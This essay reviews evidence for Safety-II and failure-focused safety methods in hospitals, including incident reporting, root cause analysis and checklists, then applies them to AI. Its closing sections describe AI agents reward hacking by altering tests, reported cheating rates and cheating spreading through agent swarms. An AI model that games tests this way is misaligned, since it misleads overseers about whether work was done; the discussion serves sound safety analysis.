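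A measure of resilience can show that a hospital has become more resilient, but researchers still have to show that more resilient hospitals harm fewer patients. Similarly, a driving test lets examiners assess drivers without waiting to see who crashes, but it is worth having only if people who can pass it crash less than people who can't. If more resilient hospitals never harmed fewer patients, over many years and with similar patients, it would be hard to say what their resilience had to do with safety.

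A hospital might use the abilities it gains from a Safety-II programme to treat more people instead of treating the same number more safely. Harm per patient would then stay the same although the programme had worked. The extra capacity could be a real benefit, but researchers should measure and describe it as a gain in capacity rather than safety.

Not every study has to count injuries. *Using natural experimental studies to guide public health action* argues that a single study need not prove every link in a causal chain. For example, people can judge a service that helps smokers to quit by how many of them quit, without waiting to count heart attacks, because other research has already established that quitting prevents heart attacks. Researchers have not yet established that better resilience scores lead to fewer injuries, so a better score alone can't show that a Safety-II intervention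 has prevented injuries.

The same standard applies to surveys of attitudes. The editorial *Implementation science* says the journal of the same name is likely to reject studies that draw far-fetched conclusions from beliefs or self-reported practice, or that present such measures as standalone evaluations. The editors are more willing to consider these measures as a step in developing a programme that researchers will later test.

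Supporters of Safety-II have proposed or used several alternatives to counting harm:

- **Resilience scores**, such as those from Hollnagel's Resilience Analysis Grid, are cheap, and an organisation can collect them every month. But staff who have just attended a course on resilience may give higher ratings because they know what a good answer looks like. Researchers could test a score by collecting it on a few hundred wards and checking whether it predicts harm over the next two years. They would also need to check that raising the score reduces harm, since well-staffed wards may have both higher scores and fewer injuries.
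- **Portfolios**, which Verhagen and colleagues suggest, would document how an organisation learned from particular events and what it changed. A ward could learn a lot from compiling one. But people choose what goes into a portfolio, and it would be hard to compare two hospitals fairly on this basis.
- **Realist evaluation** asks which parts of a programme work, for whom and in what circumstances. Researchers begin with a theory of how the programme should work, then look for evidence of each step. This suits programmes that differ between sites, and it could explain why huddles help one ward and not another. But a convincing explanation of how a programme could work is no substitute for an estimate of how much harm it prevents.

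*A new framework for developing and evaluating complex interventions*, the UK Medical Research Council's updated guidance, recommends focusing less exclusively on unbiased estimates of effect and more on information that helps people make decisions. How much this helps Safety-II depends on the decision. A ward manager choosing between two meeting formats may learn most from interviews, but a director considering closing the incident investigation team needs to know how that would affect the number of injured patients.

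### Why safety science rarely tests its theories

Other safety theories also lack evidence. *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad, 2020) reports that systematic reviews consistently find many publications about any given safety theory but very few evaluations, most of them poor. Rae and colleagues include themselves in this criticism, and Provan led the paper on guided adaptability.

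Some safety researchers describe a pattern in which somebody brings an idea into safety from a neighbouring field, companies adopt it before anyone has tested it, and researchers then spend decades elaborating it. They say this happened with Safety-II and resilience engineering, and also with behavioural safety and risk assessment. Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, had been widely used in industry for at least twenty years when a 2016 review said researchers still needed to find out whether they were effective. Leveson's accident model, STAMP, had hardly changed since 2004.

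Rae and colleagues take their standard from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that a research programme makes progress when it predicts something that rival theories don't and the prediction turns out to be true. Almost any theory of safety predicts that a hospital will improve if its staff meet every day to talk about their work, so confirming this would be little evidence for Safety-II in particular. Rae and colleagues note that researchers have yet to find a case in which the Functional Resonance Analysis Method and STAMP make different testable predictions.

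Researchers could derive more distinctive predictions from Safety-II. If studying ordinary work improves a ward's ability to cope with pressure, the benefit should be largest on short-staffed nights and small on quiet ones. There is less reason to expect this pattern if staff are only responding to attention. Hospitals already record staffing and falls by shift, so researchers could test the prediction without collecting much new data.

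Rae and colleagues also explain why so few tests take place. Managers follow standards and legislation more than evidence, regulators wait for researchers to tell them what works, and researchers can study only the organisations that let them in. Each group blames the others. Researchers can get publications and citations more easily from surveys and accident reports than from fieldwork. Rae and colleagues consider this a poor excuse, because organisations are always trying new things and need nobody's permission to collect data about themselves.

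Their own proposal, however, would not settle whether Safety-II reduces harm. They want researchers to observe and describe real work before prescribing changes, and to measure mechanisms, such as whether a manager's behaviour improves what workers know. They think researchers probably can't directly evaluate the further claim that this makes anyone safer. The arithmetic above mostly supports them for deaths, but not for common injuries in a company with a hundred or more sites. If they are right, consultants and researchers should stop saying that Safety-II makes workplaces safer, because nobody could know whether it does.

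### Better studies

Some of these obstacles are inherent in studying safety. Serious harm is rare, staff cannot be blinded to a meeting they attend, and good managers adapt a programme to their own site. Evaluations of failure-focused methods face the same difficulties.

Other obstacles come from choices made by researchers and companies. They could have included a control group more often, named one main outcome in advance, used outside evaluators, and published their injury counts. Sometimes they had good reasons not to, such as a pandemic or a tiny budget, but many of these steps cost little. For example, Condie (2026) has published and registered a protocol for a trial in a large retail company, which compares nine stores that use a hazard identification toolkit with nine that carry on as usual. The trial mainly aims to study how well the stores put the toolkit into practice, and nine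 stores per group would be too few to detect a moderate fall in injuries. Still, it shows that a retailer can commit to a plan before the results are known.

A single hospital that can't find a control group should at least measure the outcome many times before and after the change. With two years of monthly figures on each side, researchers can estimate the existing trend and check whether the outcome departed from it. This accounts for most regression to the mean and for steady improvement, but not for the effect of a new manager who arrives in the same month as the programme. Control charts, which flag any month unusually far from the average, can also give false alarms. Portela and colleagues point out that a chart with 25 points and the usual limits has a 6.5 percent chance of at least one.

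A stepped-wedge trial is more realistic if an organisation intends to introduce the programme everywhere, and the Swedish trial by Lohela-Karlsson and colleagues shows that hospitals will agree to one. Researchers would need a slower rollout to study rare harm, to keep some sites as controls for longer.

For worker injuries, the most promising design is a randomised trial within a large chain. Suppose a company has 150 stores that average two lost-time injuries each a year, with the same variation between stores as before (a k of 0.5). If half of the stores, chosen at random, start a weekly discussion of ordinary work, two years of data would be enough to detect a 30 percent fall in injuries. The German bakery trial had almost as many stores. The company should count compensation claims as well as its own injury reports, and it could give the other stores a weekly meeting on an unrelated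 subject.

Such a trial would show whether discussing ordinary work is better than discussing something irrelevant, but showing that it is better than discussing failures would take far more data. Suppose a weekly meeting about incidents would reduce injuries from 2 to 1.6 per store, and a weekly meeting about ordinary work would reduce them to 1.4. By the simple formula, detecting the difference between the two meetings would take about 590 site-years per group, eight times as many as detecting a fall from 2 to 1.4. Differences between stores would raise the number further.

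## How strong is the evidence for failure-focused methods?

The comparison of two weekly meetings assumed that discussing incidents would cut injuries by a fifth. Nobody has shown that it would, which matters when deciding whether to replace failure-focused work. If a hospital's incident investigators prevent ten serious injuries a year, a Safety-II programme that prevents eight is a bad replacement, but if they prevent none, almost any other use of their time, including one that only made staff happier, would be an improvement.

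Among failure-focused methods, the evidence for checklists is much better than the evidence for root cause analysis. Root cause analysis, like incident reporting, is a method for learning from failure. A checklist, such as one for inserting a catheter, is a specific preventive measure that staff can use without investigating anything. Critics sometimes judge the two together. In *Learning does not just happen*, Haraldseid-Driftland and colleagues note that 5 to 10 percent of hospital patients still suffer adverse events after two decades of effort, and suggest that methods "such as root cause analysis and checklists" may be inadequate.

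### Incident reporting

*How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies published between 1999 and early 2014. Eight of these compared incident reporting with other ways of finding problems, mostly reading patients' notes. Neither approach was clearly better. In an Australian intensive care unit, reports revealed more preventable incidents than the notes did, and took less work. In an English hospital, staff had reported none of the unplanned transfers to intensive care or unplanned returns to the operating theatre that were recorded in the notes.

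The other 35 studies looked at what hospitals and national agencies did with the reports. In 33 of them, hospitals or agencies corrected a procedure, for example by relabelling syringes or introducing barcodes for blood transfusions. Few researchers checked whether harm to patients then fell. Twelve studies described new staff training, but only one measured its effect on safety. Stavropoulou and colleagues also found claims of deeper changes in an organisation's goals and assumptions in ten studies, but none of the ten had enough evidence to support them.

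Some of the results are encouraging. At a British children's hospital, medication errors dropped from 9.8 to 6 per year after two people began checking each drug that the pharmacy dispensed. The hospital had also made its reporting form less punitive, so the drop is unlikely to reflect growing reluctance to report errors. Another hospital learned from its reports that falls were its most common adverse event, began assessing patients' risk of falling, and then had fewer falls that caused fractures. As with the drop in cardiac arrests at Wishaw, other changes at the same time may have contributed to these improvements.

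The best case for incident reporting comes from national systems that collect reports of rare drug reactions. Between 1969 and 2002, the US Food and Drug Administration used such reports to identify many previously unknown reactions, and 75 drug products left the market because of safety concerns. If a drug damages the liver of one patient in 10,000, most doctors who prescribe it will never see this happen, and studying the unharmed patients would not reveal the problem. Stavropoulou and colleagues found that reporting was more likely to improve safety where people had clearly defined what to report, as with drug reactions and blood transfusions.

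Most hospital reporting is much less focused. The English system received 612,414 reports in the six months to March 2012, of which about 1 percent involved severe harm or death. Stavropoulou and colleagues cite an estimate that filling in the forms took the equivalent of 1,184 full-time NHS employees. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* cites an earlier study in which only 3 percent of processed reports included written advice on preventing a recurrence. *The Rise of Patient Safety-II*, a commentary drawing on an analysis of more than 60,000 primary care incident reports, argues that health services collect too much of this data and do too little with it. That is a good argument for collecting fewer reports and analysing them better.

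Stavropoulou and colleagues did not screen the studies for quality, so their review is more likely to overstate the benefits of incident reporting than to understate them. By the standard applied to Learning from Excellence, there is good evidence that hospital incident reporting changes procedures but very little evidence that it reduces harm.

### Root cause analysis

The evidence for root cause analysis is weaker still. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a hospital where a patient received the wrong lens during a routine cataract operation. Investigators found that an assistant and the surgeon had each brought a lens into the room, and that the double check had failed. The hospital responded with training, better documentation, a poster about double checks and a new protocol that made the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens. A year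 later, another surgeon at the hospital chose the wrong lens, and another patient received it.

The investigators seem to have understood the problem, since they identified the second lens as a cause. But most of the measures that Peerally and colleagues list rely on people being more careful. A rule allowing only one lens into the room, after staff have checked it against the patient's notes, might have worked better. One case can't show how often this happens, but *Rebuilding trust in just culture* cites a study by Kellogg and colleagues in which the most common responses to a root cause analysis were training and reminders of existing policy.

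Peerally and colleagues give several reasons for such weak responses. The name "root cause" leads people to look for a single cause. Hospitals usually rely on local staff instead of professional investigators, and give them a deadline of 60 days in Britain and 45 in the United States. These staff have to keep working with the colleagues they investigate, and may stop at a cause that everyone finds convenient. Some hazards come from equipment suppliers or others whom the hospital can't control. Hospitals also seldom check what happened to the recommendations, and estimates of how many they implement range from 45 to 70 percent.

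Peerally and colleagues mostly criticise how hospitals carry out root cause analysis. They expect incident investigation to remain important, and they recommend professional investigators, stronger remedies and analysis of many incidents together. They add that few studies have examined whether the remedies work. Hospitals have therefore used the method for decades without knowing how much harm it prevents. Cooper makes the same complaint about Safety-II.

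Root cause analysis may also suit simple events, such as a lens mix-up, better than complex ones. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a review of community mental health services, reports criticism that the method is a poor way to investigate suicides, which are rare and have complex causes.

In a London study of never events published in 2020 and included in the review by Birkeli and colleagues, Anderson and Watt found 144 mismatches between demand and capacity by reading the hospital's own investigation reports. Supporters of Safety-II can point out that just under half of these mismatches had led to no proposed action. However, the investigators, who started from a failure, had still recorded many of the everyday pressures that those supporters recommend studying.

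It is also unclear how many of the mismatches deserved an action. A new rule for each one would have given staff dozens more to follow, and Safety-II's supporters already think there are too many. To find out whether the missing actions mattered, researchers would need to compare how often similar incidents recurred with and without such actions.

Khattabi, Ros and colleagues (2026) write in *Rethinking learning from incidents in healthcare* that even investigators who say they take a systems approach often end up listing deviations from procedure and recommending more training, so a change of theory alone won't fix the problem. Khattabi and colleagues want investigators to ask whether a deviation was exceptional or was how staff normally worked. That question would have been useful in the Dutch study of second checks, where staff on some wards routinely skipped the bedside check. A hospital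 could add it to its existing investigations with little extra work.

### Preventive measures

Specific preventive measures have far better evidence. Zegers, Hesselink and colleagues reviewed 60 systematic reviews in *Evidence-based interventions to reduce adverse events in hospitals* (2016), counting only outcomes such as infections, falls and deaths. Thirty of the reviews included a meta-analysis, and 17 of those found a statistically significant benefit. If none of the measures worked, one would expect only one or two significant results by chance. After grouping similar measures, Zegers and colleagues listed 14 types that seem to work.

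The table shows five of the larger effects. A ratio below 1 means less harm. The last column counts studies with a control group or a series of measurements over time, the designs Zegers and colleagues accepted.

| Measure | Harm | Pooled effect (95% confidence interval) | Studies pooled | Accepted designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist joins doctors' rounds | Adverse drug events | Odds ratio 0.23 (0.11 to 0.48) | 3 | 2 |
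| Checklists and sets of practices for central lines (catheters in large veins) | Bloodstream infections | Odds ratio 0.39 (0.33 to 0.46) | 41 | 5 |
| Reminders or stop orders for urinary catheters | Urinary infections | Rate ratio 0.47 (0.30 to 0.64) | 11 | 1 |
| Help with movement, orientation, sleep, fluids, hearing and sight | Delirium | Odds ratio 0.47 (0.38 to 0.58) | 11 | 7 |
| Programmes to improve the use of standard sepsis care | Deaths | Odds ratio 0.66 (0.61 to 0.72) | 48 | 3 |

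For a patient with a 20 percent risk of delirium, an odds ratio of 0.47 would mean a drop to about 10.5 percent. For a patient with a 4 percent risk of a bloodstream infection, an odds ratio of 0.39 would mean a drop to about 1.6 percent. None of the Safety-II tools in the earlier reviews has comparable evidence.

Some of these estimates are probably too high. Of the 17 significant effects, 14 rested on five or fewer studies with accepted designs. Extra physiotherapy seemed to cut the risk of falling by 64 percent, but the studies included only 83 patients. Two-thirds of the 60 reviews included no check for publication bias. The delirium result is the most convincing in the table, because seven of the 11 studies had accepted designs and two other meta-analyses also found a benefit.

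Many popular measures did worse. Of 15 reviews on preventing harm from drugs, only two reported significant results. Zegers and colleagues say there is still too little evidence that medication reconciliation prevents harm, although van Dijk and colleagues cite research in its favour. Rapid response teams, which treat patients whose condition suddenly worsens, reduced cardiac arrests by 26 to 35 percent in two meta-analyses. But one team of reviewers doubted its own result because mortality hadn't improved, and the randomised MERIT trial found no clear benefit.

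These results don't show that root cause analysis works, because a hospital can learn from published research that central lines cause infections and adopt a checklist without investigating any incidents of its own. Some of the measures also aren't clear examples of Safety-I. A pharmacist on a ward round takes part in ordinary work and helps doctors adjust their plans, and a rapid response team improves the hospital's ability to respond, which is one of Hollnagel's four abilities. But in each case somebody chose a particular harm, tried to reduce it and counted whether it became less common, which Safety-II programmes have rarely done.

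### Harm across whole hospitals

If these measures work, one might expect adverse events overall to have fallen. *National and Institutional Trends in Adverse Events Over Time* (Connolly, Li and colleagues, 2021) searched for studies that reviewed patients' records before and after a large safety programme. It found seven and could combine five in a meta-analysis. The share of admissions with an adverse event fell by 2.2 percentage points, or by 1.7 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.2 to 3.2) without the two weaker studies.

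The smaller figure would mean one fewer affected patient for every 59 admissions, or about 340 a year in a hospital with 20,000 admissions. The confidence interval runs from one fewer per 500 admissions to one fewer per 31. It is also unclear how much of the fall the programmes caused, because the meta-analysis compares rates before and after the programmes, not hospitals with and without one.

The results varied widely, and the I² of 84 percent means that most of the variation between studies reflects something other than chance. In Norway the rate fell from 16.1 to 13.0 percent, while in the Netherlands it hardly changed, from 6.0 to 5.7 percent. The average is therefore a poor guide to the likely effect in another country, and it is probably also too favourable. Connolly and colleagues had to leave out two studies that lacked the necessary figures, both of which had found no significant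 improvement. A statistical test also suggested that other disappointing results had gone unpublished.

The size of a measured improvement can depend heavily on the analysis. A more recent review, *The implementation of safety management systems in healthcare* (Zhelev, de Bell and colleagues, 2025), covered 53 publications from five countries, with searches up to February 2024. Only the Netherlands had based a national programme explicitly on the safety management systems of industries such as aviation. Zhelev and colleagues report that potentially preventable adverse events there fell by 45 percent, from 2.9 percent of admissions in 2008 to 1.6 percent in 2011–12. Connolly and colleagues report a smaller fall over the same period, from 2.0 to 1.4 percent, which chance could explain (p = .1). Their figures probably allow for differences between the patients, which would make them the fairer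 comparison.

A measure can greatly reduce one kind of harm while barely changing the total. If it halves a harm that accounts for one adverse event in ten, the total falls by only 5 percent, and by less if staff use the measure inconsistently. The total could also stay steady despite progress if patients have become older and sicker or if reviewers have become better at finding harm. Haraldseid-Driftland and colleagues are right that the overall record is disappointing, but checklists may still prevent the harms they target.

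### Keystone and the surgical checklist

Some supporters of Safety-II accept that these measures work but explain their success differently. Verhagen and colleagues, for example, attribute part of the fall in catheter infections during the Michigan Keystone project in intensive care to teams that adapted the checklist to their own wards. The project also put central-line supplies together on a cart, encouraged a shared sense of mission and gave nurses more authority.

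The infection figures can't show whether the adaptation or the checklist mattered more, because the project combined them. Some changes may even count as both. A nurse who moves the sterile drapes onto the cart, so that nobody has to leave the room for them, has adapted the work and made the checklist easier to follow.

Comparing the teams that adapted most with those that adapted least wouldn't settle the matter either. Teams that redesign their work probably have better leaders and more time, so they might have had fewer infections anyway.

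A new trial could separate the explanations by randomly assigning intensive care units to four groups. The first would carry on as usual, the second would use a checklist exactly as written, the third would have no checklist but would redesign how it inserts lines, and the fourth would adapt the checklist to its own work. If infections halved in the second group and fell no further in the fourth, local adaptation would explain little of the reduction. The third group would probably do worse than the fourth, because a team can't design its work around the steps that prevent infection unless somebody has told it what they are.

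The surgical checklist raises the same question. The team uses it to confirm, for example, that the patient has had antibiotics and that the instruments are sterile. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that it can also serve as a short briefing on goals, likely risks and available resources. Zegers and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of five studies in which surgical checklists were associated with 41 percent fewer complications, 43 percent fewer wound infections and 23 percent fewer deaths. The original reviewers warned that these results were not definitive without better studies.

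Wound infections and complications in general fell by almost the same amount. If only the checks on antibiotics and sterility mattered, wound infections should have fallen more, which might suggest that the conversation helped too. But the confidence intervals for these reductions are wide (21 to 59 percent for wound infections and 26 to 53 percent for complications), and a team that communicates better may also be less likely to forget the antibiotics.

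Fairly rigid measures may work well with little local adaptation. An automatic stop order, for example, prompts staff to remove a urinary catheter after a set time unless somebody decides that the patient still needs it. Across 11 studies, reminders and stop orders were associated with 53 percent fewer urinary infections. However, only one of those studies had an accepted design, and hospitals may have adapted these measures too. A trial comparing a fixed stop order with one that each ward could modify would test the value of adaptation more cheaply than repeating Keystone.

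## Should learning from success replace failure analysis in AI safety?

Few people, if any, seem to think that learning from success should replace failure analysis altogether in AI safety. Similarly, hardly anyone thinks a hospital must choose between using automatic stop orders for catheters and studying how its wards adapt on busy nights. The practical question is how much effort to move from studying failures to studying successes. AI developers have good reason to be cautious about shifting effort this way, because an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own, such as writing and running code) can appear to succeed by cheating.

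### What Hollnagel proposes

Hollnagel can sound as though he wants to replace failure analysis, for example when he urges managers to look at what goes right instead of investigating after the event. Leveson quotes a passage from the 2014 book in which Hollnagel ranks things going right above things not going wrong.

When Hollnagel addresses the question directly, he says that organisations need both failure analysis and learning from success. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes his description of Safety-I and Safety-II as "two complementary views of safety rather than two incompatible or conflicting views". *Resilience and regulation, an odd couple?* (Leistikow and Bal, 2020) reports that the theory's founders say the two must coexist at least for the foreseeable future. This is a slightly weaker commitment, since it leaves open the possibility of replacement one day.

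Even if learning from success complements failure analysis, a safety department still has to divide its budget between them. If it has five investigators and assigns two of them to watch ordinary work instead, it has replaced two-fifths of its failure analysis. Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that Safety-II theory offers little practical guidance on how to balance the two. Leveson thinks Safety-II is a step backwards, particularly if it takes resources and attention away from methods that work better.

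### Leveson's straw man charge

Leveson's best-known objection is that Safety-I is a straw man. Hollnagel wrote, for instance, that the usual practice of accident analysis assumes that designers have foreseen everything that can go wrong. Leveson replied that no engineer met in 40 years of work believed this, and that engineers talk about "unknown unknowns" because they can't foresee everything. In a 2026 version of the paper focused on health care, Leveson adds that hospitals don't wait for a crisis before introducing infection control.

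According to Leveson, ordinary safety engineering starts from hazards, which are states of a system that can lead to a loss. Giving a patient the wrong drug is a hazard even if the patient turns out to be fine. Engineers try to design hazards out before anyone is hurt, and they also learn from accidents.

Leveson is probably right about engineering, but the charge is less convincing for hospital investigations. Leveson allows that a few organisations with unsophisticated methods might fit Hollnagel's description, and a hospital that responds to a wrong lens with a poster about double checks comes close to fitting it. Leveson also has an alternative to promote, Safety-III, which treats safety as controlling hazards across a whole system. The 2026 paper credits this kind of approach with much of aviation's improvement, but many other things changed in aviation over the same decades, so an uncontrolled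 before-and-after comparison is weak evidence that the approach was responsible.

The straw man charge also applies to AI, because much failure-focused work on AI is already proactive. In red-teaming, for example, people try to make a model misbehave before its developer releases it. Advising AI companies to stop waiting for accidents would be recommending something they already try to do.

Leveson has another objection that I think matters more for AI. When nothing bad has happened for a while, people tend to conclude the risk has fallen, although only their perception of it has changed. They may then take more risks. A good record also covers only the conditions met so far. A company whose coding agent has worked safely for a year on small internal projects has learned rather little about what the agent will do with access to customers' bank details.

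### Dividing the work

Verhagen and colleagues suggest choosing an approach based on how predictable the work is. A clinic that performs the same operation many times a week, on similar patients, will do well with checklists and strict instructions. For a large team treating a patient with several interacting illnesses, another safety barrier may only add complexity, so Verhagen and colleagues would give the team a goal and let it decide how to reach it. They note that the COVID-19 pandemic left few areas of health care that did not have to adapt.

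This is sensible, but the harm a mistake could do matters as well as predictability. An AI agent that answers customers' complaints and one that adjusts valves in a chemical plant could both face unpredictable situations. Operators could reasonably let the first improvise, because a bad reply is easy to correct. The second needs firm limits on what it can do, however varied its work, because one mistake could kill people.

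Aven (2022), in *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II*, identifies a similar gap in the wider debate, where the literature on Safety-I, Safety-II and Safety-III contains little about risk. Aven argues that the concept of risk and the methods of risk analysis would help people decide which approach is suitable, and wants researchers in safety science and risk science to work together more closely. Aven does not side with either Hollnagel or Leveson.

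Organisations can also use failures to decide which successes to study. Verhagen and colleagues recommend this for hospitals that already struggle to investigate all their adverse events. If investigations keep turning up problems with patients' medicines before surgery, the hospital can study how staff normally handle those medicines, rather than choosing a topic from everything that went well. Khattabi and colleagues also keep incident investigation and build the study of ordinary work into it.

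### Accountability after harm

Investigating failures serves accountability as well as learning. Leistikow, who worked at the Dutch health care inspectorate, and Bal describe a patient who dies after a doctor orders an ultrasound scan that nobody carries out. Safety-I investigators would ask why nobody did the scan, while Safety-II investigators would ask why such orders usually lead to one. Leistikow and Bal expect that patients, politicians and the public would see a report containing only the Safety-II answer as an attempt to avoid responsibility, and would call for disciplinary action. They suggest combining the two investigations, and conclude that regulation can probably never rest on Safety-II alone.

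Leistikow and Bal are otherwise sympathetic to Safety-II and show that regulators can make some use of it. For example, Dutch providers of care for disabled people submit an annual quality report in any format they like. Inspectors use the report to start a conversation, then check its contents on site. Several providers have since begun writing guidelines for these reports, apparently because they found the lack of structure uncomfortable.

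The point about accountability applies at least as strongly to AI. If an agent deletes a company's customer records, the company will want to know what happened and what the developer has done to prevent a repeat. An explanation of how the agent usually keeps records intact could help the developer's engineers, but it would not be an adequate reply to the company.

AI developers and regulators are not yet good at answering such questions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports that organisations differ in how they define, categorise, monitor, report and analyse AI incidents, which makes it hard to compare incidents and learn from them. AI still has plenty of failures to study, whereas EUROCONTROL could argue in 2013 that commercial aviation had few accidents left to learn from.

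### Who applies these ideas to AI

Several people applied resilience engineering to AI in 2025 and 2026. Most combine it with the study of failure, and none proposes dropping failure analysis.

In a December 2025 presentation, *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, David Woods, one of the founders of resilience engineering, warns that developers overestimate how competent their algorithms are and underestimate how often surprises will occur in the real world. He wants designers to test whether people and software agents can keep coordinating after something disrupts their work. Much of his evidence comes from a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues (2025) of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. They found that automated systems sometimes counteracted the crew's attempts to recover, and that one system could hide another's misbehaviour. They also asked how automation had helped, and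 found that crews played a central role in resolving problems by changing which automated systems were active. This evidence about successful adaptation came from studying events that went wrong.

The machine learning researcher Dietterich combines the approaches more explicitly in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (2025). Dietterich starts with traditional hazard analysis, adds the detection of anomalies and near misses, and ends with continually redesigning systems so that they are "poised to adapt".

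The idea has also spread among engineers who keep large websites running. *The normal work of creating reliability* (2026), a post on Lorin Hochstein's blog, introduces Safety-II to them by observing that their systems work most of the time. In *Adapt or Drift*, a talk at a software conference in November 2026, Hatch warned that a system under sustained pressure can drift towards failure while it still seems to be operating normally.

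Software teams were already learning from some successes when they analysed failures. In *Learning From Lessons Learned*, Sillito and Pope (2024) examined 13 incident reports, containing 50 lessons, from companies such as GitHub and Slack. Some lessons came from actions that had worked, and others from problems that could have occurred but didn't. The reports linked only 29 of the 50 lessons to a planned action. The teams may have recorded actions for the other 21 elsewhere, but the shortfall resembles the trouble hospitals have in turning investigations into changes.

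Other researchers have borrowed the idea of resilience for tests:

- Bai and Ding (2026), in *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough*, ran AI agents through 120 simulated health care scenarios of increasing difficulty. They looked at how agents recovered when something blocked their work and how they treated the people affected, as well as whether they finished. As the difficulty rose, agents relied less on their own attempts to recover and more on human help.
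- *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) proposes a stress test for people who work with an AI assistant that sometimes gives bad advice. It would measure how far a person's performance falls and how long it takes to recover. Someone could do well on one task and badly on another, so the result would not be a general score for that person.

These are useful additions to tests of whether an agent completes a task. They also depend on deliberately making things go wrong, so they are compatible with failure analysis.

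*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses "resilience" mainly to mean security engineering and infrastructure policy that would limit the damage if people lost control of an AI system. This differs from the Safety-II sense of the word, so support for the proposal, which may be worthwhile, doesn't count as support for Safety-II.

### Learning from disasters

Two papers from July 2026 instead call for AI researchers to pay more attention to failure. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw lessons for AI from disasters such as the loss of the Challenger space shuttle. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model classifies things.) They argue that people usually knew about the hazards beforehand and that organisations failed to act on them, often because of deadlines, money or a culture in which bad news was unwelcome.

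One of their examples is a warning about learning from success. When Boeing added a new subsystem to the 737 MAX, it told regulators that the subsystem's good performance in a military tanker was enough evidence that it was safe. But the 737 MAX version differed in important ways, which Boeing did not explain to pilots. Fatal crashes followed, and authorities grounded the fleet for well over a year.

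A supporter of Safety-II could fairly object that Boeing hadn't studied success. It had cited a good record without asking which conditions made that record possible, and a proper study might have revealed the differences. This is a good defence of Safety-II as a method, but it does little about the practical danger that a company under commercial pressure will find it much easier to cite a record of success than to investigate one.

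Kroll and colleagues share Safety-II's assumptions that people at work usually act in good faith and that accidents can happen when every component works as designed. They therefore criticise AI developers for testing models in isolation and neglecting the organisations that use them. Their remedies include senior safety staff, rewards for employees who are habitually critical, and honest self-examination after near misses.

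Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, is more concerned with catastrophe, which Kroll and colleagues think distracts from present systems. Navaie argues that a claim that an AI system is safe should have to survive severe attempts to disprove it, not just summarize the times the system worked. If a model behaves well in 99.9 percent of tests, the other 0.1 percent are the most informative. At that failure rate, an agent handling a million requests a day would fail about 1,000 times daily.

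Navaie also checked a pilot sample of ten AI alignment papers, and none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. With only ten papers in the sample, the true share that cite one could be as high as 28 percent, but even that would be low for a field concerned with catastrophic risk.

I think Navaie is right that failures should decide whether a developer can call a system safe, but successes can still help explain failures. The airline at Bogotá could work out how much margin to add only because it had data on thousands of take-offs that ended well. Similarly, a developer who knows that an agent normally checks a file's owner before deleting the file will find it easier to see why the agent once deleted the wrong one.

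In a debate on the forum LessWrong, *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI*, one participant accepts that developers could make a language model 99.99 percent reliable at a specific task in a specific situation, but points out that models still sometimes behave badly in strange situations. Neither a long run of successes in familiar conditions nor a long list of failures already fixed provides much evidence about how a model will behave in unfamiliar conditions.

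### Skilled staff and AI agents

Nearly all the evidence for Safety-II concerns skilled people who broadly share the goal of safety. When a nurse departs from a protocol, it is reasonable to assume at first that the nurse had a good reason. This assumption is sometimes wrong, as with the Dutch nurses who skipped bedside checks out of habit, but nurses generally don't want a patient to receive the wrong drug.

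Safety-II arguably suits AI agents well because they resemble, in some ways, the people it was designed for. Hollnagel and colleagues accept "find and fix" for machines, but an AI agent is a machine whose performance varies with the situation, and engineers can't usually trace its bad decisions to one broken part.

AI agents don't have the same goals as those people. Developers often train agents to get a high score on tasks, and an agent may find a way to get the score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, an agent asked to fix a program so that it passes a set of tests might alter the tests instead. It would have adapted skilfully to an obstacle, and anyone who looked only at the score would count the run as a success.

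Some AI models cheat often in safety tests. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from the company's own tests. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Rates on everyday tasks could be quite different.

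Even a low rate of cheating is a problem for anyone who collects successful runs, because cheating makes a run more likely to succeed. If an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and every cheat passes an automatic check, every run in which it cheated will be counted as a success.

| Runs in which the agent cheats | Honest runs that pass the check | Passing runs that are cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 50% | 40 of 520 (8%) |
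| 4% | 5% | 40 of 88 (45%) |
| 50% | 50% | 500 of 750 (67%) |
| 50% | 5% | 500 of 525 (95%) |

On hard tasks, an agent that cheats only 4 percent of the time could still produce nearly half of its apparent successes by cheating, because honest attempts seldom pass. These are also the tasks developers would most like to learn from.

AI agents can copy each other's bad examples. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Sumer Vaid reported 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A scheme modelled on Learning from Excellence that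 showed agents each other's best work could easily spread cheating if nobody checked how the work was done.

However, Vaid also found that rejecting the teammate's cheat gave little protection. This is a problem for failure-focused learning too, because an agent may copy a cheat even when it is labelled as a failure. It might be better for developers to study cheats without showing the examples to agents.

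### How the agent got there

Supporters of Safety-II have a good reply, because they want people to study how a result came about. A Safety-II analyst would read the record of what the agent did instead of relying on the score. Leistikow and Bal make the same distinction in health care, where the absence of harm doesn't mean that care went right, just as a driver who hasn't crashed isn't necessarily safe. An analyst who read the record of the altered tests would probably notice the cheating, but a developer who investigated only failed runs would never look at that record.

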